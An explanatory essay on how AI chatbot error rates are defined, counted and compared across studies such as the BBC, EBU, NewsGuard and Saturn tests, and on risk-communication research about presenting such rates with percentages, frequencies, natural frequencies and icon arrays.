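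About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose days, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The Europeans most often chose 30% of the time, and they most often picked days as the *least* appropriate reading. Several people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. One woman in Berlin said that if you look up and see 100 clouds, 30 of them are black.

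Most people could correctly restate the number as 3 in 10 or as odds of 7 to 3 against rain, but they didn't know what it was a percentage of. Gigerenzer and colleagues give a medical example in which the same confusion did more harm. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, meaning that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many patients thought they would have a problem in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters, and he didn't find out until he changed his wording.

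The researchers suggest adding a sentence to the forecast, explaining that it rains on 3 of every 10 occasions when meteorologists make this prediction, and that the percentage doesn't describe how long, where or how much it will rain. This specifies that the percentage is a share of occasions, but they didn't test how many readers would understand the sentence. Misreading the forecast made little difference to what people planned to do. Those who understood it said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, on average, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to the region.

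Experts on medical communication give the same advice. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, recommend always defining the reference class, including the period it covers. They criticise "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" and prefer "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes".

### What "wrong 10% of the time" leaves out

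A user who reads that an AI is "wrong 10% of the time" may think that one answer in ten is wrong, or that a tenth of each answer is. To interpret the figure, the user would need to know:

- which questions the testers asked, and how they chose them
- whose questions these were, in what language and from which country
- whether the testers counted whole answers or single claims
- what they counted as an error, and how serious it had to be
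- whether they counted a refusal to answer as an error
- which version of the model they tested
- whether the model could search the web.

An AI tool's error rate can depend on the language it is tested in. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 AI tools on the same ten pro-China false claims in two languages. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*). The error rate can also depend on the user's country. When the UK consumer organisation Which? asked five AI tools about travel insurance without mentioning the UK, three of them gave information that was irrelevant to a British customer.

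An error rate measured without web search may not apply to someone who has search switched on. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests in which models did poorly at fact-checking from built-in knowledge alone and improved unevenly with search.

### The same answers, counted four ways

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about medicines, and each answer contains 10 factual claims. A pharmacist checks all 1,000 claims and finds 40 false ones, spread over 30 answers. In 8 of those answers, a false claim could harm a patient. Another 20 answers contain no false claims but leave out a warning the user needed.

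| What the pharmacist counts | Count | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 of 1,000 claims | 4% |
| Answers with a mistake that could cause harm | 8 of 100 answers | 8% |
| Answers with at least one false claim | 30 of 100 answers | 30% |
| Answers with a false claim or a missing warning | 50 of 100 answers | 50% |

All four figures are correct, and a company could advertise 4% while a critic published 50%. The gap between claims and answers grows with the length of the answer. If errors are independent, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one false claim is

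error rate per answer = 1 − (1 − error rate per claim)^n

If each claim has a 4% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has a 34% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 30 claims has a 71% chance. (The example has 30% because some answers contain several errors.) So a chatbot that starts writing longer answers can have a higher error rate per answer even if each claim is as reliable as before. It can also lower its error rate per claim by padding its answers with safe, obvious facts.

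NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a per-claim figure from researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that about 1 in 9 claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. If each overview made five claims, and each claim had an independent 1 in 9 chance of lacking support, about 45% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. Unsupported claims can still be true, and only a small fraction of those the researchers found were fabricated.

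Which count is more useful depends on what the user does with the answer. Someone who pastes the whole answer into a report should want the rate per answer. The man with the headache needs only one number from the answer, so the error rate for claims about doses would be more useful to him.

### Do refusals count?

Chatbots sometimes decline to answer, and the error rate depends on how testers count those refusals. Axios published the counts from a 2024 NewsGuard audit based on 19 false stories from a Russian disinformation network. Of 570 responses, 181 repeated the false story, 245 debunked it and 144 were refusals. The published rate of 32% is 181 out of 570. Excluding refusals would make it 181 out of 426, or 42%, and counting them as failures would make it 325 out of 570, or 57%.

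This choice can also change how much the error rate appears to rise or fall over time. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to 0% as chatbots gained web search, so the share of responses that answered without repeating the falsehood also rose, from 51% to 65%. As a share of the questions that chatbots answered, false answers rose from 26% to 35%, which is well short of doubling.

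*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a NewsGuard comparison, counts refusals as failures. It reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western chatbots, and that refusals are the main reason for the gap. A user who wants an answer may well call a refusal a failure, but a refusal doesn't leave anyone with a false belief. Publishing refusals separately would let readers calculate the failure rate with or without them.

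### Why published rates disagree

Several organisations have tested chatbots since late 2024, and their results look contradictory. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* describes how BBC journalists rated answers about current events. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then extended the test to 18 countries in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). NPR and NewsGuard tested responses to foreign propaganda. Saturn, a British firm that sells AI software to financial advisers, tested 18 models on questions about money for *Artificial Authority* (2026). Which? ran a smaller test on the same subject, and Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online.

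| Test | Questions | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, December 2024 | 100 about the news | Answers with a significant issue, on seven criteria | 51% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | 30 about the news, in 14 languages | Answers with a significant issue, on five criteria | 45% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 based on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran | Chatbot answers that fell short of a clear debunking | About 25% |
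| Saturn, September 2026 | 121 about money, each asked five times | Answers that failed to include every required item | 57% |
| Which?, 2026 | 15 common ones about money | Marks for accuracy | 58–67% of the marks |

In a like-for-like comparison of the BBC's own results, the rate fell from 51% in the first news study to 37% in the second. The second study's overall rate was 45%, but the EBU warns against comparing that directly with the earlier 51%, because the 45% figure combines many publishers.

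"Significant issue" is also broader than "wrong". The later study's criteria, as listed in Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week*, covered sourcing, context and editorialising as well as accuracy. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that 81% of answers had some problem. According to the EBU (2025), 20% had major accuracy issues. Google's Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. An answer with a bad source can still be true, although it is harder for a user to check.

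Saturn's rate is high partly because its marking was strict. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, explains that an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If an answer needs six items and a model gets each right nine times in ten, the model will pass only about 53% of the time. More than half of the failures were omissions. Fabricated rules made up 6.1% of failures, or between 3 and 4 of every 100 answers. Omissions should count, since leaving out a tax deadline can be expensive, but a reader who takes 57% as the share of answers containing false statements will be badly misled.

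The Which? scores measure something different from Saturn's, although they look similar. The testers gave each answer marks for accuracy, so a score of 67% doesn't mean that 33% of the answers were wrong. Every answer could have been two-thirds right. Others judge the advice by what it encourages people to do. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, reports that AI advice encourages people to save more, diversify their investments and take less risk as they age. An answer could do all this and still fail Saturn's test because it left out one figure.

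Full Fact reported in August that several models had given it misinformation. Calculating an error rate requires the number of answers as well as the number of errors. Forty errors would be alarming in 60 answers but not in 6,000. The rate also depends on the subjects the charity chose. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects ranging from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID. Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots did give outdated rules as current, and they sometimes presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

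### Hard questions and everyday ones

Testers often choose questions on which they expect AI systems to fail. NPR and NewsGuard asked about each false story twice, once neutrally ("did this happen?") and once as if it were true ("why did this happen?"). Google objected that such queries are rare. Suppose a chatbot fails on 25% of them but on only 3% of a user's other questions, and that 1 in 100 of the user's questions is of this kind. The user's overall error rate is then

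0.01 × 25% + 0.99 × 3% ≈ 3.2%

Someone who applied the 25% to everything would overestimate the error rate nearly eightfold. A milder selection can also change the error rate. GPT-4o mini, for example, did much worse on the trivia questions that Steyvers and colleagues selected than on the full set.

Hard questions are useful because easy ones may produce too few errors to compare systems, and because a user who has just seen a suspicious story online needs the error rate for suspicious stories. Difficulty also doesn't explain every high error rate. By Saturn's standard, its models failed on 88% of the hard questions, which combined several tax rules with exact figures, but also on 46% of the easiest ones, which needed no calculation.

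### Rates for models that have changed

Companies now release new models every few weeks, but people keep citing published error rates for much longer. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, June 2026) cited the BBC's finding that more than half of chatbots' answers about the news had significant errors. Those answers were 18 months old by then, and the BBC had counted significant issues of all kinds, not only errors. A month later, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) repeated the 45% figure from the previous year's study.

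Users can't correct an old figure by assuming that AI has improved since. On the BBC's measure, assistants improved between the two studies, but NewsGuard's rate of false answers rose in the year to August 2025. A product can also change without a new model, for instance when a company gives it web search.

Publishing a test can also change its results. After NPR showed Microsoft the queries on which its search engine Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Repeating the test would then give a lower error rate on those questions, even if answers to similar ones had not improved. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which took part in the EBU study, says in its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the EBU and its members are looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Using new questions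 in each round would help keep fixes that cover only the old ones from lowering the measured error rate.

### Worse than what?

A user deciding whether to ask a chatbot also needs to know how often the alternative is wrong. A chatbot with a 25% error rate is a better choice than the user's own searching if that goes wrong 40% of the time, but a worse choice than a reliable leaflet.

Unusually, NPR measured such a baseline. It ran the same 30 queries on four search engines and counted a failure when the only relevant results on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. For this comparison, it counted an AI answer as a failure only if the answer didn't challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often.

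The test was lenient to both search engines and chatbots. A search engine passed if it returned one sound link, even if most users would have clicked on another. A chatbot could pass with a late caveat. Meta AI, for example, treated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers as real reporting and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. NPR compared what the tools displayed, and people who read the results might have reached different conclusions. Still, the search engine baseline changes how the chatbots' failure rate looks. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such questions right with a search engine would be "ecstatic".

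Saturn's 57% is hard to interpret for the same reason. It would be damning if human advisers failed 5% of the time when writing without follow-up questions and marked by the same all-or-nothing standard. If they failed 50% of the time, the 57% would reflect the strictness of the standard more than the quality of Saturn's advice.

### How narrow should the class be?

The man with the headache would like the error rate for questions like his, about adult doses of common painkillers, when they are put to the current version of his chatbot with search on. That rate would fit his question better than one for all medicine questions, but it would be less precise because there are fewer answers to count. Suppose testers have checked 1,000 answers about medicines and found 80 wrong. The error rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval (the usual statistical margin for chance) of about 6% to 10%. If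 only 25 of those answers concern painkiller doses and 2 are wrong, the rate is again 8%, but the interval is 1% to 26%.

Google objected that the 15 queries Which? used were "not a representative sample size". This combines a complaint about the number of questions, which determines how precise an error rate is, with one about how testers chose them, which determines whom the rate represents. Which? chose its questions from search trends, so they may well resemble what people ask, but 15 are too few for a precise rate. If 5 of 15 answers were wrong, the true rate could be between 12% and 62%.

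Saturn collected more than 10,000 responses, but to only 121 different questions. The repeats show how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but they add little information about the thousands of money questions that Saturn didn't ask.

For an error rate near 8%, testers would need about 400 different questions to get the margin of error below 3 percentage points either way. Covering 50 medical topics to that standard would mean checking 20,000 answers, and repeating this for each new model. Rates for broader classes of questions take less work to keep current, so a practical compromise is to publish one rate for all questions about medicines and separate rates only for the few topics, such as doses, where errors are most dangerous.

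## Which ways of showing a rate do people understand best?

After testers choose a reference class and count the errors, someone has to express the result in words, numbers or a picture. A company whose chatbot gets 8 of 100 medicine questions wrong could describe it as "92% accurate", "wrong 8% of the time", "wrong about once in 12 answers" or "occasionally wrong". Most of the research on which version people understand comes from medicine, where doctors and leaflet writers have long had to explain the chances of side effects.

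A US project called Making Numbers Meaningful reviewed 316 papers that compared ways of giving health probabilities to people without medical training. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) reports 1,119 separate findings from these papers. Two of the project's articles deal with single probabilities, such as the chance of one side effect. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers what people can do with a probability, such as remember it, compare it with another or calculate with it. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with how large a chance seems and how much it worries people.

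A format that makes an error rate seem larger doesn't necessarily improve understanding. It would bring people who had underestimated the rate closer to the truth but move those who had overestimated it further away. Ancker and colleagues did not assess whether these impressions were accurate. Most of the experiments measured what readers took in and believed, but not what they then decided.

The reviewers rated the evidence on each comparison as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient, depending on how credible the experiments were and how consistent their results were. The table gives some of the main ratings, using a 10% chance as the example.

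| Comparison | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "1 in 10" or "10 in 100" | The chance seems larger as "1 in 10" | Strong |
| "10%" or "10 in 100" | The chance seems the same size | Strong |
| "10%" or "10 in 100" | Experiments disagree on which is easier to find or remember | Insufficient |
| "Common" or the number it officially stands for | The chance seems larger as "common" | Strong |
| Rates out of the same total or out of different totals | Calculations are more accurate with the same total | Strong |
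| "90% succeed" or "10% fail" | Success seems likelier as "90% succeed" | Strong |
| Icons for the whole group or only for those affected | The chance seems larger with only those affected | Strong |
| Icon array, bar chart or pie chart | Experiments disagree on which makes numbers easier to find or remember | Insufficient |
| "10%" or "9.966%" | "10%" may be easier to remember | Weak |

Most of the findings rated as strong evidence are about people's impressions. The evidence on how well people find, remember, compare and calculate with the numbers is mostly weak or insufficient, often because no two experiments tested quite the same thing. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues conclude that no single format is best for every purpose. The evidence is clearer on which formats to avoid.

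### Words such as "rare"

The European Commission once set a fixed vocabulary for drug leaflets to describe how likely side effects are. In *Words or numbers?*, Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) pooled ten randomised trials of this vocabulary. Participants read a short leaflet that used either numbers or the official words, then estimated the chance of each side effect.

| Term | Official meaning | Extra chance estimated by readers of the word, compared with readers of the number |
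|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 percentage points |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 35 percentage points |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 11 percentage points |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10 percentage points |

People who read "rare" therefore put the chance at 10% or more on average, at least a hundred times what the word officially means. Other words don't seem to solve the problem. Büchter and colleagues cite a study of general practice in which people took "rarely" to mean 7.5% and "almost never" to mean 9.9%, though individual answers varied widely. By that reading, a chatbot that gets 8% of its answers wrong is "rarely" wrong, while a drug leaflet would call a side effect that frequent "common".

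Numbers worked better, but in the trials that reported accuracy, only 9% to 50% of the people who had just read a number gave the right one. Some may have struggled with the arithmetic, and others may have thought their own risk was above average. People who read numbers were also more satisfied with the information, by about half a point on a six-point scale.

Two British research groups ran all ten trials, nearly all with imaginary prescriptions, so the effects may be larger or smaller elsewhere. It is also unclear whether to print a word next to the number. One of the trials suggests that the word brings back some of the inflated impression, but in an experiment in Ancker and colleagues' review, people answered questions about a number better when a word accompanied it.

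### Percentages, counts and "1 in 12"

There is only poor evidence for showing rates as simple frequencies, such as "8 in 100", rather than percentages, though writers on risk often recommend it. Ancker and colleagues rate only one experiment on finding or remembering such numbers as highly credible. In that experiment, by Woloshin and Schwartz in 2011, people found the right figure in a table about a drug more easily when it was a percentage than when it was a frequency or both together. Two less credible experiments contradict each other, and a third found no difference. On calculation, three findings favoured percentages and five showed no difference.

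Specialists have also disagreed about whether the format changes how large a risk seems. Trevena and colleagues wrote in 2013 that people may see a risk as larger when it is given as a frequency than as the equal percentage, especially if they are less comfortable with numbers. Ancker and colleagues found five experiments that compared the two formats directly, and none showed a significant difference. A sixth experiment did show one, but it put one format in a table and the other in running text, so the layout may have caused the difference.

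A company could therefore publish either "8%" or "8 out of 100". The count's one practical advantage is that it sounds unfinished until the writer says what the 100 are, but a percentage can include the same information, as in "8% of answers about medicines".

The "1 in X" format is a worse choice. In 16 of 22 findings, people saw a chance as larger or more worrying when it was written this way. The format also makes some comparisons awkward, because the number after "in" gets bigger as the risk gets smaller. A user comparing a chatbot that is wrong "1 in 12" times with one that is wrong "1 in 20" times has to remember that 20 is better. The evidence that people make more mistakes with these comparisons is weak, since two good experiments found the problem and two others didn't. Still, Trevena and colleagues advise against the format for every purpose. For example, 1 in 9 claims in Google's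 AI Overviews were found to lack support, and this result would be easier to compare with others if it were written as 11 in 100.

Rates are also harder to compare when their denominators (the totals) differ. Suppose one chatbot is wrong in 8 of 100 answers and another in 30 of 500. The second is wrong less often (6% against 8%), but 30 errors look worse than 8. In four experiments, people calculated more accurately when the totals matched. It is less certain that large counts also distort people's impressions. In a well-known pair of experiments, people reacted more to the number of cases than to the total, but most later comparisons of denominators found no such effect.

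Small totals are probably easier to remember too. In one small experiment, people recalled rates out of 100 or 1,000 better than rates out of 5,000 or 10,000, mainly because they forgot the larger totals. But a total of 100 can be too small when a product has both frequent and rare errors. If 8% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and 0.4% are dangerous, the dangerous ones come to less than one answer in 100. Using 1,000 for both rates gives 80 and 4, which are whole numbers and easy to compare.

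Decimals rarely help readers. In a large experiment that Ancker and colleagues describe, people remembered a cancer risk best when it was given as a whole number, and their recall got worse with each added decimal place, up to three. An error rate of "7.96%" would also suggest a precision that few tests of AI systems have.

Relative changes can mislead more seriously. Büchter and colleagues recount that in 1995, British newspapers and letters to doctors reported that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was only 0.014 percentage points, but many women stopped taking the pill, which led to unwanted pregnancies and abortions. Similarly, a company can truthfully advertise half as many chatbot errors whether it cut the error rate from 0.2% to 0.1% or from 40% to 20%. Users need to see the rates before and after the change to tell these cases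 apart.

### "92% right" or "8% wrong"

A chatbot's accuracy and its error rate give the same information, but people react to them differently. Ancker and colleagues found 11 experiments on good outcomes, such as a vaccine working. In all of them, people thought the outcome was more likely when they were told the chance of success rather than the chance of failure. Results for bad outcomes, such as side effects, were mixed. Four findings showed that people thought the outcome was more likely when they were told the chance that it would happen rather than the chance that it wouldn't, and four showed no effect.

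If people respond to an AI's right answers as they do to other good outcomes, "92% right" will make a chatbot seem more reliable than "8% wrong" does. Framing can also change what people choose. In a classic problem, 600 people have a disease. One treatment is certain to save 200 of them, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. More people choose the gamble when the same options are described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people are certain to die under the first treatment. The reviewers found moderate to strong evidence of an effect on health behaviour or intentions for only three manipulations: framing, "1 in X" and anecdotes.

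Accuracy and error rate also give different impressions of progress. When a model's accuracy rises from 92% to 96%, the gain looks modest, but its error rate has halved, from 8% to 4%. The error rate may be more useful to someone who relies on the model every day, since it shows that they have half as many mistakes to catch.

One remedy is to state both sides, as in "Of 100 answers, 92 were right and 8 were wrong." The extra number may make the message slightly harder to remember. In one experiment on breast cancer treatment, people did better with a picture that highlighted only survival than with one that highlighted both survival and deaths. A second experiment by the same researchers didn't find this difference, so the drawback is probably small.

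### Natural frequencies

A simple frequency, such as "8 in 100", describes one event, while natural frequencies describe two connected events, such as having a disease and testing positive for it, by starting with one group of people and dividing it step by step. Ancker and colleagues use "natural frequencies" only in this second sense, because using the term for both had made the evidence look contradictory.

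Trevena and colleagues illustrate the difference with a test for bowel cancer. Suppose 0.3% of people have the cancer, the test is positive for 50% of those who have it, and it is also positive for 3% of those who don't. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has cancer? The percentages are hard to combine because each is a share of a different group. In natural frequencies, the problem becomes:

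- Of 10,000 people, 30 have the cancer, and 15 of these test positive.
- Of the 9,970 without it, about 300 also test positive.
- So 315 people test positive, and 15 of them have cancer, which is about 5%.

The counts already reflect how rare the disease is, so the reader only has to add the positive tests and divide. Trevena and colleagues report that several studies, and a review by the medical research network Cochrane, found natural frequencies better than conditional probabilities for problems of this kind. The case for natural frequencies is therefore much stronger than the case for writing "8 in 100" instead of "8%".

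AI systems that sort things into categories pose the same problem. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) ran an online experiment with 377 people in the United States, reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information, here the AI.) Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person was to be over 21. They then saw an AI's verdict, "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could change their estimate.

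Half the people in the photographs were over 21. The AI was right about 83% of those over 21 and 70% of those under. Its "under" verdicts were more reliable than its "over" verdicts, though it would be natural to assume the reverse from these percentages. For every 200 people, the AI would call 87 under 21 and be right about 70 of them (80%), and it would call 113 over 21 and be right about 83 of them (73%).

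| | AI says "over" | AI says "under" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People over 21 | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| People under 21 | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Verdicts that are right | 66 of 90 (73%) | 56 of 70 (80%) | 122 of 160 (76%) |

The 83% is a share of the people over 21, so it is found by reading across the first row. A user who has just seen the verdict "over" needs to read down the first column. The AI calls many younger people "over" by mistake, and these 24 errors make that verdict less reliable. With probabilities, the same calculation requires Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability:

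Pr(over 21 | AI says "over") = (0.825 × 0.5) / (0.825 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

The researchers told about half of the participants the 83% and 70% figures and repeated them with every verdict. At the end, these participants had the order of the two rates backwards, estimating that the AI was right 70.9% of the time when it said "over" and 62.2% when it said "under".

The experiment doesn't support blaming the percentages for this ranking, because participants who received no figures also ranked "over" verdicts as more reliable, at 65.1% against 58.3%. The 83% and 70% figures alone aren't enough to work out which verdict is more reliable. That also depends on the share of people who were over 21, and participants never learned that it was half. If the share had been 70%, an AI with the same two figures would have been right in about 87% of its "over" verdicts and 63% of its "under" verdicts.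 The two verdicts are equally reliable when about 55% of people are over 21, so a participant who thought that most of the faces belonged to people over 21 could reasonably have ranked "over" verdicts higher.

Mistakes of this kind can harm people. If a tool detects 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags only 5% of those that students wrote themselves, a teacher might conclude that there is a 95% chance that a flagged student cheated. But if 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, the tool flags 90 of these and 45 of the 900 that students wrote, so one in three flagged students is innocent. If only 20 are AI-written, the tool flags 18 of them and 49 of the others, so most of the flagged students are innocent.

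A company can also do the calculation for its users and say, "When this tool flags an essay, it is right two times in three." This is easier to read than a table of counts, and Ancker and colleagues note that it is good practice to spare readers the arithmetic. But the figure only applies where AI-written essays are as common as they were in the test. A teacher who sees the counts can at least notice that the test assumed 100 cheats in 1,000. Natural frequencies would also suit a chatbot that marks some answers as unsure, because they show how many marked and unmarked answers are wrong.

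### How to build an icon array

An icon array turns a count into a picture. For a chatbot that is wrong in 8 of 100 answers, it could look like this, with a filled circle for each wrong answer:

```
● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
```

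A picture of 8 errors in 100 answers has to include the 92 right answers, because a row of 8 filled circles doesn't show how many answers the errors came from. Ten findings come from comparing pictures of the whole group with pictures of only the affected cases. In five, people judged the chance to be larger when the rest of the group was missing, and the other five showed no difference. Ancker and colleagues call this evidence strong, and the experiments that found the effect were mostly the more credible ones. In two experiments, people answered questions about a rate less well when a row of only the affected icons appeared next to the number.

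The icons for wrong answers should also be grouped together, because scattering them makes the picture harder to read. There is moderate evidence that people find it easier to pick the larger of two chances when the coloured icons form a block. Scattering is more realistic, since nobody knows which answers will be wrong. It doesn't seem to change how large a chance looks.

Two highly credible experiments in medicine found that people remembered a rate better when it was shown with small human figures instead of plain blocks, which is one of the few strong results on memory. This result is hard to apply to a chatbot's error rate, because each icon stands for an answer, not a person. Human figures could suggest that 8 out of 100 *users* get wrong answers while the other 92 are safe. Small speech bubbles might be a reasonable substitute, but these experiments don't show whether people would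 remember the rate any better with them than with circles.

A number should accompany the array. Adding a complete array to a rate such as "8 in 100" doesn't change how large the chance seems, according to ten findings that Ancker and colleagues rate as strong evidence. Replacing the number with an array tends to make the chance seem smaller. Seven of twelve findings showed this and five showed no difference. The reviewers also rate this evidence as strong, which seems a little generous. A company that wanted its error rate to look low could publish the array without the number.

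The number of icons matters when rates are small. Bradley, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, randomly assigned 858 people in the UK, mostly mothers and pregnant women, to see childbirth risks in one of seven formats: 10 figures, 100 figures, 10 circles, 100 circles, a bar chart, a pie chart or words. When people compared a risk of 2 in 100 with one of 4 in 100, 15% of those who saw 10 figures chose the wrong one, against 2% of those who saw 100 figures. An array of 10 can show risks this small only as fractions of an icon.

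Across all the comparisons in that survey, the array of 100 figures had the best average score, at 97.5%. The next best format scored 95.8%, a trivial difference, and the researchers did no statistical tests. Nearly every format worked because 86% of the participants had a university education.

### Bar graphs and numeracy

Icon arrays don't clearly beat bar graphs, despite their good reputation. Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, tested both with 407 people online. The graphics showed the five-year risk of major stroke or death for each of three treatments for a blocked neck artery. Participants identified the treatments with the highest and lowest risks, and the researchers rated their understanding as high only if they got all three answers right.

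Half of the participants had made at least one mistake on an earlier test of their ability to work with numbers and read graphs. The test included converting 1% to 10 in 1,000.

| Participants with high understanding | Icon array | Bar graph |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 121 of 197 (61%) | 123 of 210 (59%) |
| No mistakes on the numeracy and graph test | 83 of 101 (82%) | 75 of 103 (73%) |
| At least one mistake on the test | 38 of 96 (40%) | 48 of 107 (45%) |

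The format made almost no difference overall, but people's skills made a very large difference. Icon arrays may suit skilled readers and bar graphs the others, but neither gap was statistically significant. Scalia and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which people on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, understood bar graphs better. The trial also didn't compare shapes alone, because the icon array showed the people who neither had a stroke nor died, and the bar graph left them out.

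Two-thirds of the participants preferred the bar graph, mostly because they found it easier to read, even though they didn't understand it better. People can also prefer a format they understand less well. In Bradley and colleagues' survey, some people who did badly on the numeracy questions preferred the array of 10 figures, but they compared risks better with the array of 100.

Low numeracy is too common to treat as an exception. Scalia and colleagues cite estimates that about 22% of Americans can solve only one-step arithmetic problems and that a third have difficulty with standard graphs. A simpler message may help these people more than a better picture. Error rates for two chatbots should also be in the same format, so that users can compare them without having to convert 1% to 10 in 1,000.

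### When the rate itself is uncertain

An icon array can also show the margin of error around a rate. If the error rate is about 8% but could be anywhere from 6% to 10%, the array would have 6 dark icons for errors, 4 lighter ones for the uncertain part and 90 pale ones for right answers.

*Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* (Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman, 2021) compared ways of showing a risk range in a study of 1,300 UK adults. Participants read a genetic report about a fictional woman with a gene variant that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The report gave her risks as ranges, such as 2 to 5 out of 8 women. Some people saw only text, and others also saw an icon array that marked the range with shading, a colour gradient or arrows.

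None of the three designs clearly beat the others. People who saw any array remembered the exact figures a little better than those who saw only text, but they still averaged less than half the available points (3.75 out of 8, compared with 3.15). They also scored slightly better on two of three measures of the main message, for example that breast cancer was more likely than ovarian cancer. On two of the three measures, the gain was largest among people who had not finished upper secondary school.

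People can also misread the designs. In earlier interviews, one person thought the shaded women were those who had gone without treatment. A chatbot user might think four lightly shaded icons stand for partly wrong answers, so the picture would need a short explanation.

Recchia and colleagues had no group that saw a single figure without a range, so they couldn't measure whether the range made the report harder to understand. Other experiments provide weak evidence that it does, because people answer questions about "10%" somewhat more accurately than questions about "8 to 12%". A sensible compromise would be to lead with "about 8 in 100" and give the range in a second sentence.

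### Moving pictures

An icon array on a screen can be animated or interactive. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, found that only 24 of 181 studies of graphics for health probabilities had tried either. In some, participants experienced a risk one case at a time, for instance by clicking on squares to find out whether each one hid a person with the disease. In others, the icons moved to show randomness, parts of the picture were highlighted in sequence, or participants drew the graph themselves.

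On the whole, animated and interactive designs did no better than still pictures. In one study, animated arrays made people worse at picking the larger of two chances, and in another, people who drew a graph became worse at choosing the best treatment. Some experiments found that people learned more from an animation than from numbers alone, but a still picture might have helped just as much. A chatbot company could let users page through 100 sample answers with the wrong ones marked, but the medical evidence gives no reason to expect this to work better than a grid and a sentence stating the error rate.

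### From side effects to wrong answers

Making Numbers Meaningful covers only health data, so applying its results to AI errors takes some guesswork. Its advice about the numbers themselves is most likely to carry over. Rates such as "1 in 12" and "1 in 20" are harder to compare because they have different denominators, whether they describe chatbot errors or the effects of a drug.

A patient usually either gets a drug's side effect or doesn't, whereas a chatbot user may receive hundreds of answers, some right and some wrong. This could make an error rate easier to understand. Applying the rate to their own experience misled the Prozac patients, but it would do less harm here. A user who takes "8 in 100 answers" to mean 8 in 100 of their own answers is roughly right, as long as their questions resemble the ones in the test.

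Users may find it harder to tell whether 8 in 100 is a lot. Patients have the same difficulty, and there is weak evidence that showing them the average risk helps them judge whether their own is high or low. A baseline like NPR's search engine results could help chatbot users in the same way.

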